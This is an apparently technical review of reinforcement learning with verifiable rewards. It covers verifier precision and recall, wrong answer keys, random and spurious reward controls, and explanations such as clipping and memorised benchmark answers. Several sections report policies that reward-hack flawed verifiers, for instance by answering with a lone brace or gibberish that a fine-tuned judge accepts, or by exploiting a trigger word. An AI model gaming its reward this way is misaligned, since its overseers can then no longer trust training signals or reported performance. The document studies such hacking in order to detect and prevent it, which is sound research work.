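Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. A verifier that accepted any response of a certain length mostly delayed training, and its false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3. A trigger also does less harm if it works only some of the time. When wrong responses containing "python" were rewarded 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to clean training. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated only from true verdicts, so it can't depend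 on how often the false positive occurs. A more likely reason is that, at 50%, a correct response earns on average twice as much as a wrong one with the keyword.

Occasional use of the true verifier helped in some runs. With the true verifier on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued improved after a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1 because the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. A policy can therefore perform well even when the verifier's false-positive rate is high late in training, provided the policy rarely gives a wrong answer.

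### A more accurate judge and a worse policy

Huang and colleagues studied naturally occurring verifier errors. They measured precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Three rule-based checkers for mathematics had precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%, and recall fell to 78% on a harder dataset.

The researchers built a hybrid verifier to recover the missing 14%. Math-Verify checks each response first, and a language model judges only the ones Math-Verify rejects. The judge was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, used either as released or after fine-tuning for verification. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training. The table gives the judge's precision and recall on the responses Math-Verify rejected, averaged over four datasets.

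| Judge added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek model as released | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on both static measures, but the policy trained with it did worse. The last column understates the decline because it gives the best checkpoint of each run. Huang and colleagues periodically had GPT-4o judge responses to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's estimate of accuracy did not rise with it, and by the end of the run that estimate had dropped steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the judge accepted both. With the other two verifiers, the training reward stayed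 close to GPT-4o's estimate.

The 1.7-point difference between the best checkpoints would be weak evidence by itself. The gap between the two rewards is much stronger evidence, and the researchers also saw hacking on a second mathematics dataset and on general science questions.

The static figures did not show this weakness. On DeepscaleR, the dataset used for training, the judge's precision was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.69 after. The results given for random guessing imply that both versions accepted only about 2% to 4% of the wrong responses that reached them. A model attempting a problem almost never answers with a lone brace, so the judge's verdict on a brace did not affect these figures, but it mattered a great deal once the policy had learned to give that answer.

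Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of answers made of empty symbols and the original accepted 23.6%, but the policy hacked only the fine-tuned judge during training. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. If so, a stronger policy might still hack it. Gibberish also became one of the policy's two main tricks, even though fine-tuning had cut the judge's acceptance of it from 20.8% to 10.6%.

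Higher accuracy does not in itself make a judge easier to hack. xVerify-3B-Ia had higher precision and recall than either version of the DeepSeek judge (0.90 and 0.78) and accepted at most 1.1% of answers in the main attack categories. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate. Unlike the DeepSeek judges, xVerify gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this leaves a deceptive answer less text to influence, although xVerify also differs in training data and size.

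### Wrong reference answers

An error in the answer key is also systematic, because it recurs every time the prompt comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared two kinds of wrong key. One used wrong answers that the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had itself given. The other used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. (These random labels differ from random rewards, because each label stays fixed for its problem.)

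The first kind of key came from earlier work, but many of its "wrong" answers were right. Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, a checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Using GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100.

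Training on the model's own wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10.0 points below clean training on three groups of mathematics benchmarks. This was no better than rewarding the policy for putting any answer in a box. Random labels did far more harm, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The harm from the model's own errors grew from 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the answer key to 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

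Neither result follows from J. If every reference answer is wrong and the comparison is accurate, the verifier rejects all correct responses, so J equals minus the false-positive rate and cannot be positive. The analysis of random errors would predict collapse for both keys. But the policy trained on its own errors did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, and up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts.

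The policy's average reward was 149% higher when it was rewarded for its own wrong answers than in clean training. This is partly because Zhu and Kang chose problems for which the key consisted of answers the model had already given. They describe a loop in which training entrenches mistakes the model was already inclined to make, and they report less varied output and shorter responses.

The collapse under random labels is harder to explain. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a label affects training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. A random number will seldom match any of 16 rollouts, and a group without a match gives no update, so such labels should mainly waste prompts. The occasional matches may cause the collapse by rewarding responses that guess a plausible whole number without working anything out, or the cause may be something else in the set-up.

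The corrections for random error did not help. Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms with half the answer key wrong. They included the forward correction by Cai and colleagues and supplied it with the true noise rate. All five algorithms stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. The forward correction assumes the same false-negative rate for all correct responses, but here the rate is 1 on mislabelled problems and close to 0 on the others.

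Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL. They checked 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples. This is the study's best evidence that the problem extends beyond constructed cases, because the errors occurred naturally and the models are much larger than those in most verifier research.

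The high rewards in Zhu and Kang's runs suggest that a policy can exploit wrong labels of this sort, although Gupta and Joshi count them among the errors it cannot exploit. These errors have no shared trigger, so learning the wrong answer to one problem doesn't help the policy on the next. By contrast, a policy that learns to write a lone brace can use it on every problem. This may be why wrong labels lower performance by about 10 points, while the worst triggers eliminate nearly all of it.

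### How error rates drift during training

Both error rates depend on the policy's responses, so they can change during training even if the verifier stays the same. The table lists evidence from policies in training separately from comparisons of fixed models.

| Verifier | What changed | Measured during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic check that accepts near misses | False-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps | Yes, with a planted error |
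| Arithmetic check that rejects English | False-negative rate fell from nearly 1 | Yes, with a planted error |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek judge | Reward parted from GPT-4o's estimate after about 450 steps | Yes |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate | Yes |
| Weak judge of medical rubrics | Wrong share of newly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% | Yes |
| Rule-based mathematics checkers | Recall was lower on responses from stronger models | No |
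| Judge without reference answers | Rejected 68% of weak models' wrong responses and 17% of strong models' | No |

The rubric result comes from a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, which found no such trend with a strong judge. Drift does not always occur. In Zhang's experiment, false positives from weak test suites did not grow over 800 steps.

The last two rows compare different models, though they are often taken as evidence of drift. A single policy may behave differently as it becomes stronger under a particular verifier. Huang and colleagues infer that rule-based checkers will reject more correct answers as policies improve. Training could also have the opposite effect, because a policy gets more reward when it writes answers in a form the checker can read. Policies trained with Math-Verify, for example, learned to box their answers. Both effects may occur at once, and comparing fixed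 models can't show which is larger.

Even the measurements from real training are incomplete. Huang and colleagues tracked the gap between two average rewards, which for a policy with accuracy a is

training reward − oracle reward = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate.

False positives and false negatives offset each other, so if a policy is right half the time and both error rates are 10%, the gap is zero. xVerify's tiny gap is therefore good evidence that the policy had not found a way to exploit the verifier on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in reference-based checkers as an untested hypothesis. Egashira and colleagues measured both error rates at every step, but only for errors they had planted. The same measurement is still needed for the errors that an ordinary checker or judge makes.

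### What a benchmark score can support

A static score can rule a verifier out. In the training experiment by Yan and colleagues, the least accurate judges did worst, and there is little reason to train on a verifier that fails on ordinary responses. A static test can also reveal specific faults that engineers can fix. If the test responses come from the policy about to be trained, the test gives a fair estimate of the verifier's error rates in the first few training steps.

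A benchmark score cannot rank two good verifiers by the policies they will produce, and a low false-positive rate does not prevent collapse. In one result that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy against the same judge with ten random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses. The judge's benchmark score was the same in all ten runs, so it could not have been used to predict which ones would collapse.

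A tester who suspects a trigger can get some of the missing information before training by sampling the policy, counting how often the trigger appears and using trusted verdicts to estimate its conditional advantage. This works only for triggers that someone has thought of and that the policy already produces.

An on-policy test repeats the audit during training, on fresh rollouts from the current policy. A trusted judge labels random samples of accepted and rejected responses. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of rollouts, 5% of the accepted sample is wrong and 10% of the rejected sample is correct. Then 3% of all rollouts are wrong but accepted and 36% are wrong and rejected, so the false-positive rate is 3/39, or about 8%. Another 57% are correct and accepted and 4% are correct but rejected, so the false-negative rate is 4/61, or about 7%. The same labels give the policy's true accuracy,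 61%, and reading the wrongly accepted responses may reveal a trick they share.

The interval between tests matters because failures can appear at very different points in training. The false-positive rate approached 1 within about 50 steps in the arithmetic runs, the policy converged on its exploit within about 170 steps in the runs with ten seeds, and problems began after about 450 steps with the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge. A single check at step 200 would have been too late for the first two and too early to detect the third.

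The trusted judge can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before deciding. The policies' responses also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as their reference. If the reference judge is a language model, people need to read some of the responses it approves.

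## Random and spurious rewards as control conditions

A policy trained with a verifier may improve for reasons that have little to do with the verifier's verdicts. For example, training may have made it finish its answers, or rely more on a method it already knew. To test for this, researchers repeat the run with a different reward and keep everything else the same, including the starting model, the problems, the number of updates and the final test.

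In a negative control, the reward carries no information about whether a response is correct. If the policy improves anyway, accurate verdicts were not necessary for that improvement. A positive control uses the most trusted reward available and shows how large a gain the set-up can detect. The final test has to use held-out problems because training rewards are not comparable between runs. For example, a coin-flip reward averages one half whatever the policy learns. Even with informative rewards, policies in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, earned more training reward when trained on a single domain than on a mixture, but did not necessarily score higher on benchmarks.

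### Five rewards for one training run

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five binary (0 or 1) rewards. They call a reward spurious if it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if |
|---|---|
| True answer (positive control) | its answer matches the reference answer |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training |
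| Format | it contains a box with something in it |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority-vote answer known to be wrong |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads |

The random reward is the only strict negative control among these rewards because its advantages don't depend on what the model wrote. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, explains this in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

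The wrong-answer run also used different training problems from the other runs. Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, so this policy trained on a harder set. Training with the true-answer reward on the same subset would give a cleaner comparison.

The positive control compares answers automatically and may reject some correct ones, so a better verifier could in principle outperform it.

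### Why a random reward should teach nothing

Suppose each response receives a reward of 1 with probability γ, regardless of its content and of the other rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group add up to 0. Because no response is more likely than another to win the coin flip, they all have the same expected advantage, which must therefore be 0:

E[A_i] = 0.

If exactly one of four responses is rewarded, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A given response is rewarded a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is ¼ × 1.73 − ¾ × 0.58 = 0.

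Without clipping, each response contributes its advantage multiplied by g_i, the gradient that makes that response more probable. The coin flip is independent of the response, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[A_i × g_i] = E[A_i] × E[g_i] = 0.

This argument doesn't depend on the policy's accuracy. Being usually right doesn't help a policy learn from random rewards, because although most of its rewarded responses are correct, Shao and colleagues point out that most of its penalised responses are too. In the terms used earlier, a coin flip has a J of 0.

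The policy can still change when the expected update is zero, because each step moves it in some direction and these movements can add up over hundreds of steps. Average accuracy can also change. If a random step in one direction gains 10 points and an equally likely step in the opposite direction loses 2, accuracy rises by 4 points on average. A zero expected update does rule out a steady push towards correct answers, so a large gain that recurs from run to run needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation.

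### Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, on the DeepscaleR problems. They ran 300 steps, each with 64 problems and 16 responses per problem, and used no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

The table gives the gains in percentage points. The MATH-500 gains at step 150 are calculated from the accuracies the researchers report for that step, and those at step 300 are averages over ten steps.

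| Reward | MATH-500, step 150 | MATH-500, step 300 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 28.8 | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 | not stated |
| Wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 | 10.3 |

These figures come from the June 2025 version of Shao and colleagues' paper. The abstract of the February 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the two main figures, 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with true answers.

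The ranking of the weaker rewards depends on when training stops. The format reward was ahead of the random reward by 6.4 points at step 150 but behind it by 7.6 at step 300. Lambert's May 2025 post also reported a larger gain for the format reward (19.8 points) than for the random reward (15.8), and a gain of only 24.6 points for true answers. The finding that every reward brought a large gain is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of the rewards.

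The random-reward result didn't depend on a particular reward probability, γ. Shao and colleagues also tried γ values of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in a step would contain any reward, so very few updates were enough. When γ was 0, every advantage was 0 and the model did not change, as expected.

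Part of the gain was available without any training. Replacing the default prompt with a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as much as 300 steps of random rewards. Other meaningless prompts did not always help, but the result shows how low the default starting score was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers including this one, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved. Testing the untrained model with a well-chosen prompt is thus an additional control that requires no training.

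### Other models and newer problems

The gains from spurious rewards mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0% on MATH-500, improved significantly only with true answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved with true answers and majority vote, but the spurious rewards left its score level or lower.

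Model size may also affect how much random rewards help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 training steps to benefit from them and gained only 4.9 points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the text of the June version gives the same spurious-reward gains on AMC as on MATH-500, to the decimal place, which is probably a copying error.

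The results also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly did best when rewarded for true answers, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so some of these changes are negligible. On AIME 2024, by contrast, the random reward produced two-thirds of the gain from true answers. The researchers suspect that the newer problems are further from what Qwen saw in pretraining, and that spurious rewards mainly draw out what a model already knows.

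### Reading the two controls together

A random-reward run can show whether an experiment is able to test a verifier. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score by 24 points, and rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by almost as much. If a team trains the same model with a new verifier and also gains 24 points on MATH-500, the result can't show whether the verifier is good, because a useless one could have produced the same gain.

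The team needs a different model or benchmark, or enough repeated runs to measure a small difference reliably, because this result doesn't show that the verifier is bad.

The positive control is needed because a random-reward run that shows no improvement can also mislead. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, hardly improved with any reward. A random reward's failure to improve such a model is therefore not reassuring, because rewards based on true answers barely improve it either.

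| Random reward | Trusted reward | Example | Can the pairing test a verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | Clear gain | Qwen2.5-3B on Python: +0.6 and +8.0 | Yes |
| Large gain | Slightly larger gain | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500: +21.4 and +29.1 | Only if it can resolve small differences |
| Little change | Little change | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on mathematics | No |

The first example is the experiment by Rad and colleagues described earlier. To test a theory of noise, they included a condition with both error rates at 0.5, which makes each verdict a coin flip. Training on these random verdicts produced almost no improvement across five runs, so the gain from clean unit tests in the same experiment is good evidence that accurate verdicts mattered. The example also shows that the problem doesn't occur with every Qwen model and task.

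Shao and colleagues applied similar reasoning to two published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the policy's own majority answer on the test problems and one that trains on a single problem. Both matched true-answer training on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. The comparison may be unfair to the single-problem method, because Shao and colleagues used the same training problem for every model and left out a component of the original recipe. Their Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original team's checkpoint scored 71.2%.

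### Why 29.1 minus 21.4 is not the verifier's contribution

The 7.7-point difference between the two gains can be credited to accurate verdicts only if their effect simply adds to that of the random reward.

Suppose a policy can gain 20 points by switching to a method it can already use. Random rewards might cause the switch by accident. Accurate verdicts would also cause it, because the better method is rewarded more often, and might add another 8 points. Subtracting the control's gain would leave only 8 points for the verdicts, although they could have produced all 28 on their own. Subtraction can also overstate the verdicts' effect if random updates damage the policy in some respects, because that damage lowers the control's score and widens the difference between the runs.

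The difference also changes during training. It fell from 13.2 points at step 150 to 7.7 at step 300, mainly because the random-reward run was still catching up. The estimate of the verifier's contribution therefore depends on how long the experiment runs.

Chance also affects the difference between the two final scores. MATH-500 has 500 problems. If the scores were proportions from separate tests of that size, the usual 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 13 points. Testing both policies on the same problems and averaging over steps should narrow this interval, but the interval doesn't include the variation between training runs.

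That variation can be very large with random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times on stored responses with random rewards. Its accuracy on synthetic word problems started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80.0%. Someone who ran this control once could have concluded that random rewards do nothing or that they work extremely well. The result also weakens any claim that only Qwen models can improve under random rewards, although the checkpoint came from an intermediate stage of training, whereas Shao and colleagues tested the finished model.

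With many runs of each kind, the average difference measures how much better training on trusted verdicts is than training on coin flips, in this set-up and after this many steps. It doesn't divide the 29.1 points into a part due to the verifier and a part due to everything else.

### What each control can rule out

Different controls test different explanations for an improvement. A random reward tests for causes that don't depend on what is rewarded, such as exposure to the training problems, a bias in the algorithm or luck. If the policy improves under the tested verifier but not in repeated runs with a random reward, these causes are unlikely to explain the improvement.

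However, a coin flip changes which problems the policy learns from. Bay and Yearick estimate that a real verifier gives every response the same verdict in 44% of groups of eight. With fair coin flips, this would happen in fewer than 1% of groups, so the control makes updates on easy and impossible problems that the verifier's run would skip. Shuffling the verifier's verdicts among the responses in each group would avoid this. Each problem would keep the same number of rewards, but they would be randomly assigned to its responses, and the expected update without clipping would still be zero.

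A random-reward run that shows no improvement doesn't prove that the verifier's judgement of correctness mattered. The policy may have learned only to present its answers in a form the checker can read. The format reward tests this explanation because it is given for any answer in the required format, whether or not the answer is correct. If it produces the same gain as the verifier, learning the format may be enough to account for the result.

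The format reward is nevertheless partly informative, because a response that breaks off or repeats itself is usually wrong and often has no box. On MATH-500, 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses initially had a readable answer and 49.4% were correct. If every correct response had a box and every unreadable one had none, the format reward would have accepted all the correct responses and about 58% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.42, compared with 0 for a coin flip. Some of this difference arises because the checker counts an unboxed answer as wrong even if the mathematics is right. Once every response has a box, they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

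Majority vote tests whether training needs an outside answer key, and isn't a negative control. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with majority-vote rewards came within 2 points of training with the true answers, so the key added little. But the more often a model's majority answer is right, the closer this reward is to the positive control, and a similar gain then doesn't show whether accurate verdicts are necessary.

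The wrong-answer reward goes further and never rewards a correct response. A gain under it shows that the policy can improve on the benchmark without being rewarded for correct responses. It doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant, because the experimenters used the reference answers to decide which labels were wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest two ways the reward could still help. Many wrong labels are close to the truth, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. The policy also has to finish its response and state an answer that the checker can read, as with the format reward. The control is also weaker if some labels thought to be wrong are right, as Zhu and Kang found with an answer key of this kind.

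*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests a different reward for wrong answers, an inverted reward that gives 1 to every wrong response, however careless, and 0 to every correct one. Its J is −1. The wrong-answer reward, by contrast, gives credit for only one plausible mistake per problem. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the inverted reward made performance collapse. Describing either reward only as "rewarding incorrect answers" therefore leaves out a detail that could reverse the outcome.

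A control can also test a specific explanation for the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run, and its answers are more accurate when it reasons this way. Shao and colleagues tested whether this habit explained the gains by adding to each reward the condition that the response not contain the word "python". The format reward then no longer produced gains. The wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, though less well on harder competition problems, and the correct-answer reward still produced gains. More frequent use of code could therefore explain the gains from the format reward, but it can't fully explain those from the other two.

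Such a condition can itself carry information about correctness. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, included code in 98% of its responses, but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest. The format and wrong-answer rewards, neither of which rewards correctness, made this model worse on their own. With the ban on Python added, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively, probably because the ban steered it away from writing code, which was hurting its accuracy.

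### How later studies have used random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* recommends, in its lay summary for ICML 2026, including spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls and testing on several model families. Later studies have also used random rewards for other purposes.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* uses random and spurious rewards to test for contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in a model's earlier training data, by comparing results on an established benchmark with results on newly generated problems. On the new arithmetic problems, correct rewards led to steady improvement while random rewards gave unstable results, so comparing the two on these problems could distinguish an informative reward from an uninformative one.

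Mao and colleagues define a checkpoint's reachability as the performance it can attain through further training. They train with random rewards to measure how much of that performance is attainable without feedback on correctness. For checkpoints from the later part of OLMo-2's pretraining, correct rewards worked but random rewards remained weak. After the developers switched to a more selective mixture of training data, random rewards could also produce large gains.

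A flat result on one checkpoint doesn't carry over to a later checkpoint of the same model, so a run used as a control on a verifier has to start from the same checkpoint as the experiment it is meant to test.

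## Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

A coin-flip reward does not favour correct answers on average, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with one using GRPO. Researchers have offered four explanations: GRPO's clipping rule, memorised test answers, the model's strength, and its state before training. Each implies conditions under which the gains should disappear, so experiments can test it.

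### How clipping could favour likely tokens

The earlier argument that the average update is zero left out clipping. Clipping matters when a trainer collects a large batch of rollouts, splits it into smaller sets and updates the policy after each set. By the later sets, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. For each token, the trainer measures the change with the ratio

ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the response.

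It then maximises, for each token,

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here A is the response's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer limit. ε is commonly 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

If the advantage is positive, training raises the token's probability. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the expression becomes a constant and the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once the ratio falls below 0.8. Fair coin flips make positive and negative advantages of the same size equally likely, so the average update depends on the ratio.

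| Token's ratio | Push if A is positive | Push if A is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping therefore tends to bring ratios back into the range from either side, but its effect depends on a token's starting probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. When ε is 0.2, a token that started above about 0.83 can't reach the upper limit, so it can receive only the upward push. For example, a token that started at 0.9 would need a probability of 1.08 to reach that limit, but it still receives the upward push if its probability falls below 0.72. A token that started at 0.02 can be pushed down if its probability rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016. Over many updates, this difference could make the policy's likely choices even more likely.

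Shao and colleagues call this a clipping bias and argue that it amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining. Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason in Python code, which is associated with more accurate answers. Under spurious rewards, the frequency of code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, which could raise the model's score. A model without a frequent and useful behavior to amplify would gain nothing, which is consistent with the weak results on Llama 3 and OLMo2.

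The increased use of code shows that training made an already common behavior more frequent, but it doesn't show that clipping was the cause. Anything that makes a policy more consistent could have the same effect.

### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear when it is turned off. Mao and colleagues point out that an appendix to Shao and colleagues' paper reports occasional high-scoring runs without clipping. Clipping therefore can't be necessary for all of the gains, though it might still make them more frequent or more stable.

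*Exploration vs Exploitation* presents stronger evidence against the clipping account. The researchers repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepscaleR problems with random rewards. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while runs with clipping could get worse. The declines with clipping conflict with the large gain that Shao and colleagues obtained with clipping on the same model and dataset. Either the two set-ups differ in some important way, or chance strongly affects the results.

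Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. From the average, the researchers calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction made by the upper limit. They concluded that the correction is too small to provide a useful learning signal.

This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its effects partly cancel from step to step, while a small correction that always pointed the same way would accumulate. After t steps, random movements add up roughly in proportion to √t and consistent ones in proportion to t. If the ratio were exactly 17 and every correction pointed the same way, the two totals would be equal after 289 steps (17²). Shao and colleagues trained for 300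 steps. The bound therefore can't rule out the clipping account, but this isn't enough to support it, because the real ratio may be much larger than 17 and the corrections may not point the same way.

Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, consistently fell in the runs with clipping and rose in those without it. Accuracy sometimes improved in both groups, so it can improve without the output becoming less varied.

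Clipping also kept training stable. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. But around step 150, its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Mao and colleagues did 55 runs on OLMo-2 checkpoints with clipping on, but it never took effect because no token's probability ratio left the range of 0.8 to 1.2. Of the 15 runs that used random rewards and groups of four, 5 still gained more than 10 points on synthetic word problems, and one rose from 16.0% to 85.5%. Clipping can't have caused these gains, although the gains on Qwen could have a different cause.

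### Memorised answers

According to the contamination account, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included the MATH-500 problems and their answers, and training with almost any reward makes the model recall more of them. If so, the model should be able to complete MATH-500 problems when given only part of the text, and random rewards should not raise its scores on new problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests both predictions. To test the first prediction, the researchers gave models the opening 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. A gap this large is hard to explain unless Qwen had seen many of the problems before. To test the second, they used the newly generated arithmetic problems described earlier. Only correct rewards brought stable gains on these problems.

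Neither test directly shows that recall caused the gain on MATH-500. Random rewards may not make a model recall an answer, even if it has memorized the text of the problem. The generated problems are new, but they are also plain arithmetic, so a habit that helps with the competition mathematics in MATH-500 may be useless on them.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that built VerifyBench) looked for signs of recall inside the model. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on spurious rewards. Their control was LiveMathBench, a problem set they consider free of leaks.

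They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. Qwen's perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high throughout.

Yan and colleagues next copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. In Qwen, recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report strengthening and weakening the effect by scaling particular parts of these layers.

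This supports recall as one cause of Qwen's gains, but the study has important limits. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which could include questions the model had learned to solve or to answer in a readable format. The perplexity results also come from training on wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about coin-flip rewards.

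Scores on LiveMathBench also improved slightly, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out abilities the model already had. Either explanation would mean that spurious rewards can raise scores by means other than recall.

The OLMo-2 results are harder to explain by recall. Mao and colleagues generated their word problems from templates and tested on 200 held-out problems, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers. It may well still have known how to solve such problems. Its later pretraining included similar word problems and the GSM8K training set, and the training and test problems could share templates. Memorised answers may explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't explain every gain under random rewards.

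### Model strength

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that strong models benefit more because they give fewer wrong responses that a coin flip could reward. To formalise this, the researchers consider a group of G responses, n of them correct. They measure each reward relative to the group's mean and add up the results for the correct responses. With a perfect verifier, the total is n(1 − n/G). They define damage as the amount by which random rewards lower this total, and show that

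average damage = n(G − n)/G, with variance n(G − n)/(4G).

In a group of 16 responses with 8 correct, the average damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the average falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66. This fits the researchers' observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training for models that start near 70% than for those that start near 50%.

However, the formula is symmetric, so a group with only 2 correct responses also has an average damage of 1.75. The average therefore can't explain why strong models should do better than very weak ones. The researchers add that when most responses are correct, less of the damage comes from groups in which mistaken rewards outnumber missed ones, and this does distinguish strong models from weak ones.

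A bigger problem is that damage measures a loss compared with perfect rewards. Random rewards give correct responses an average total of zero, so the average damage equals the entire signal a perfect verifier would have provided. The model can explain why the damage is smaller for some policies, but not why any policy improves.

The experiments partly support the account. On past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, although it had improved on the easier DeepscaleR problems. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, made steady early gains on the AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not match the 7B model's gains on MATH-500.

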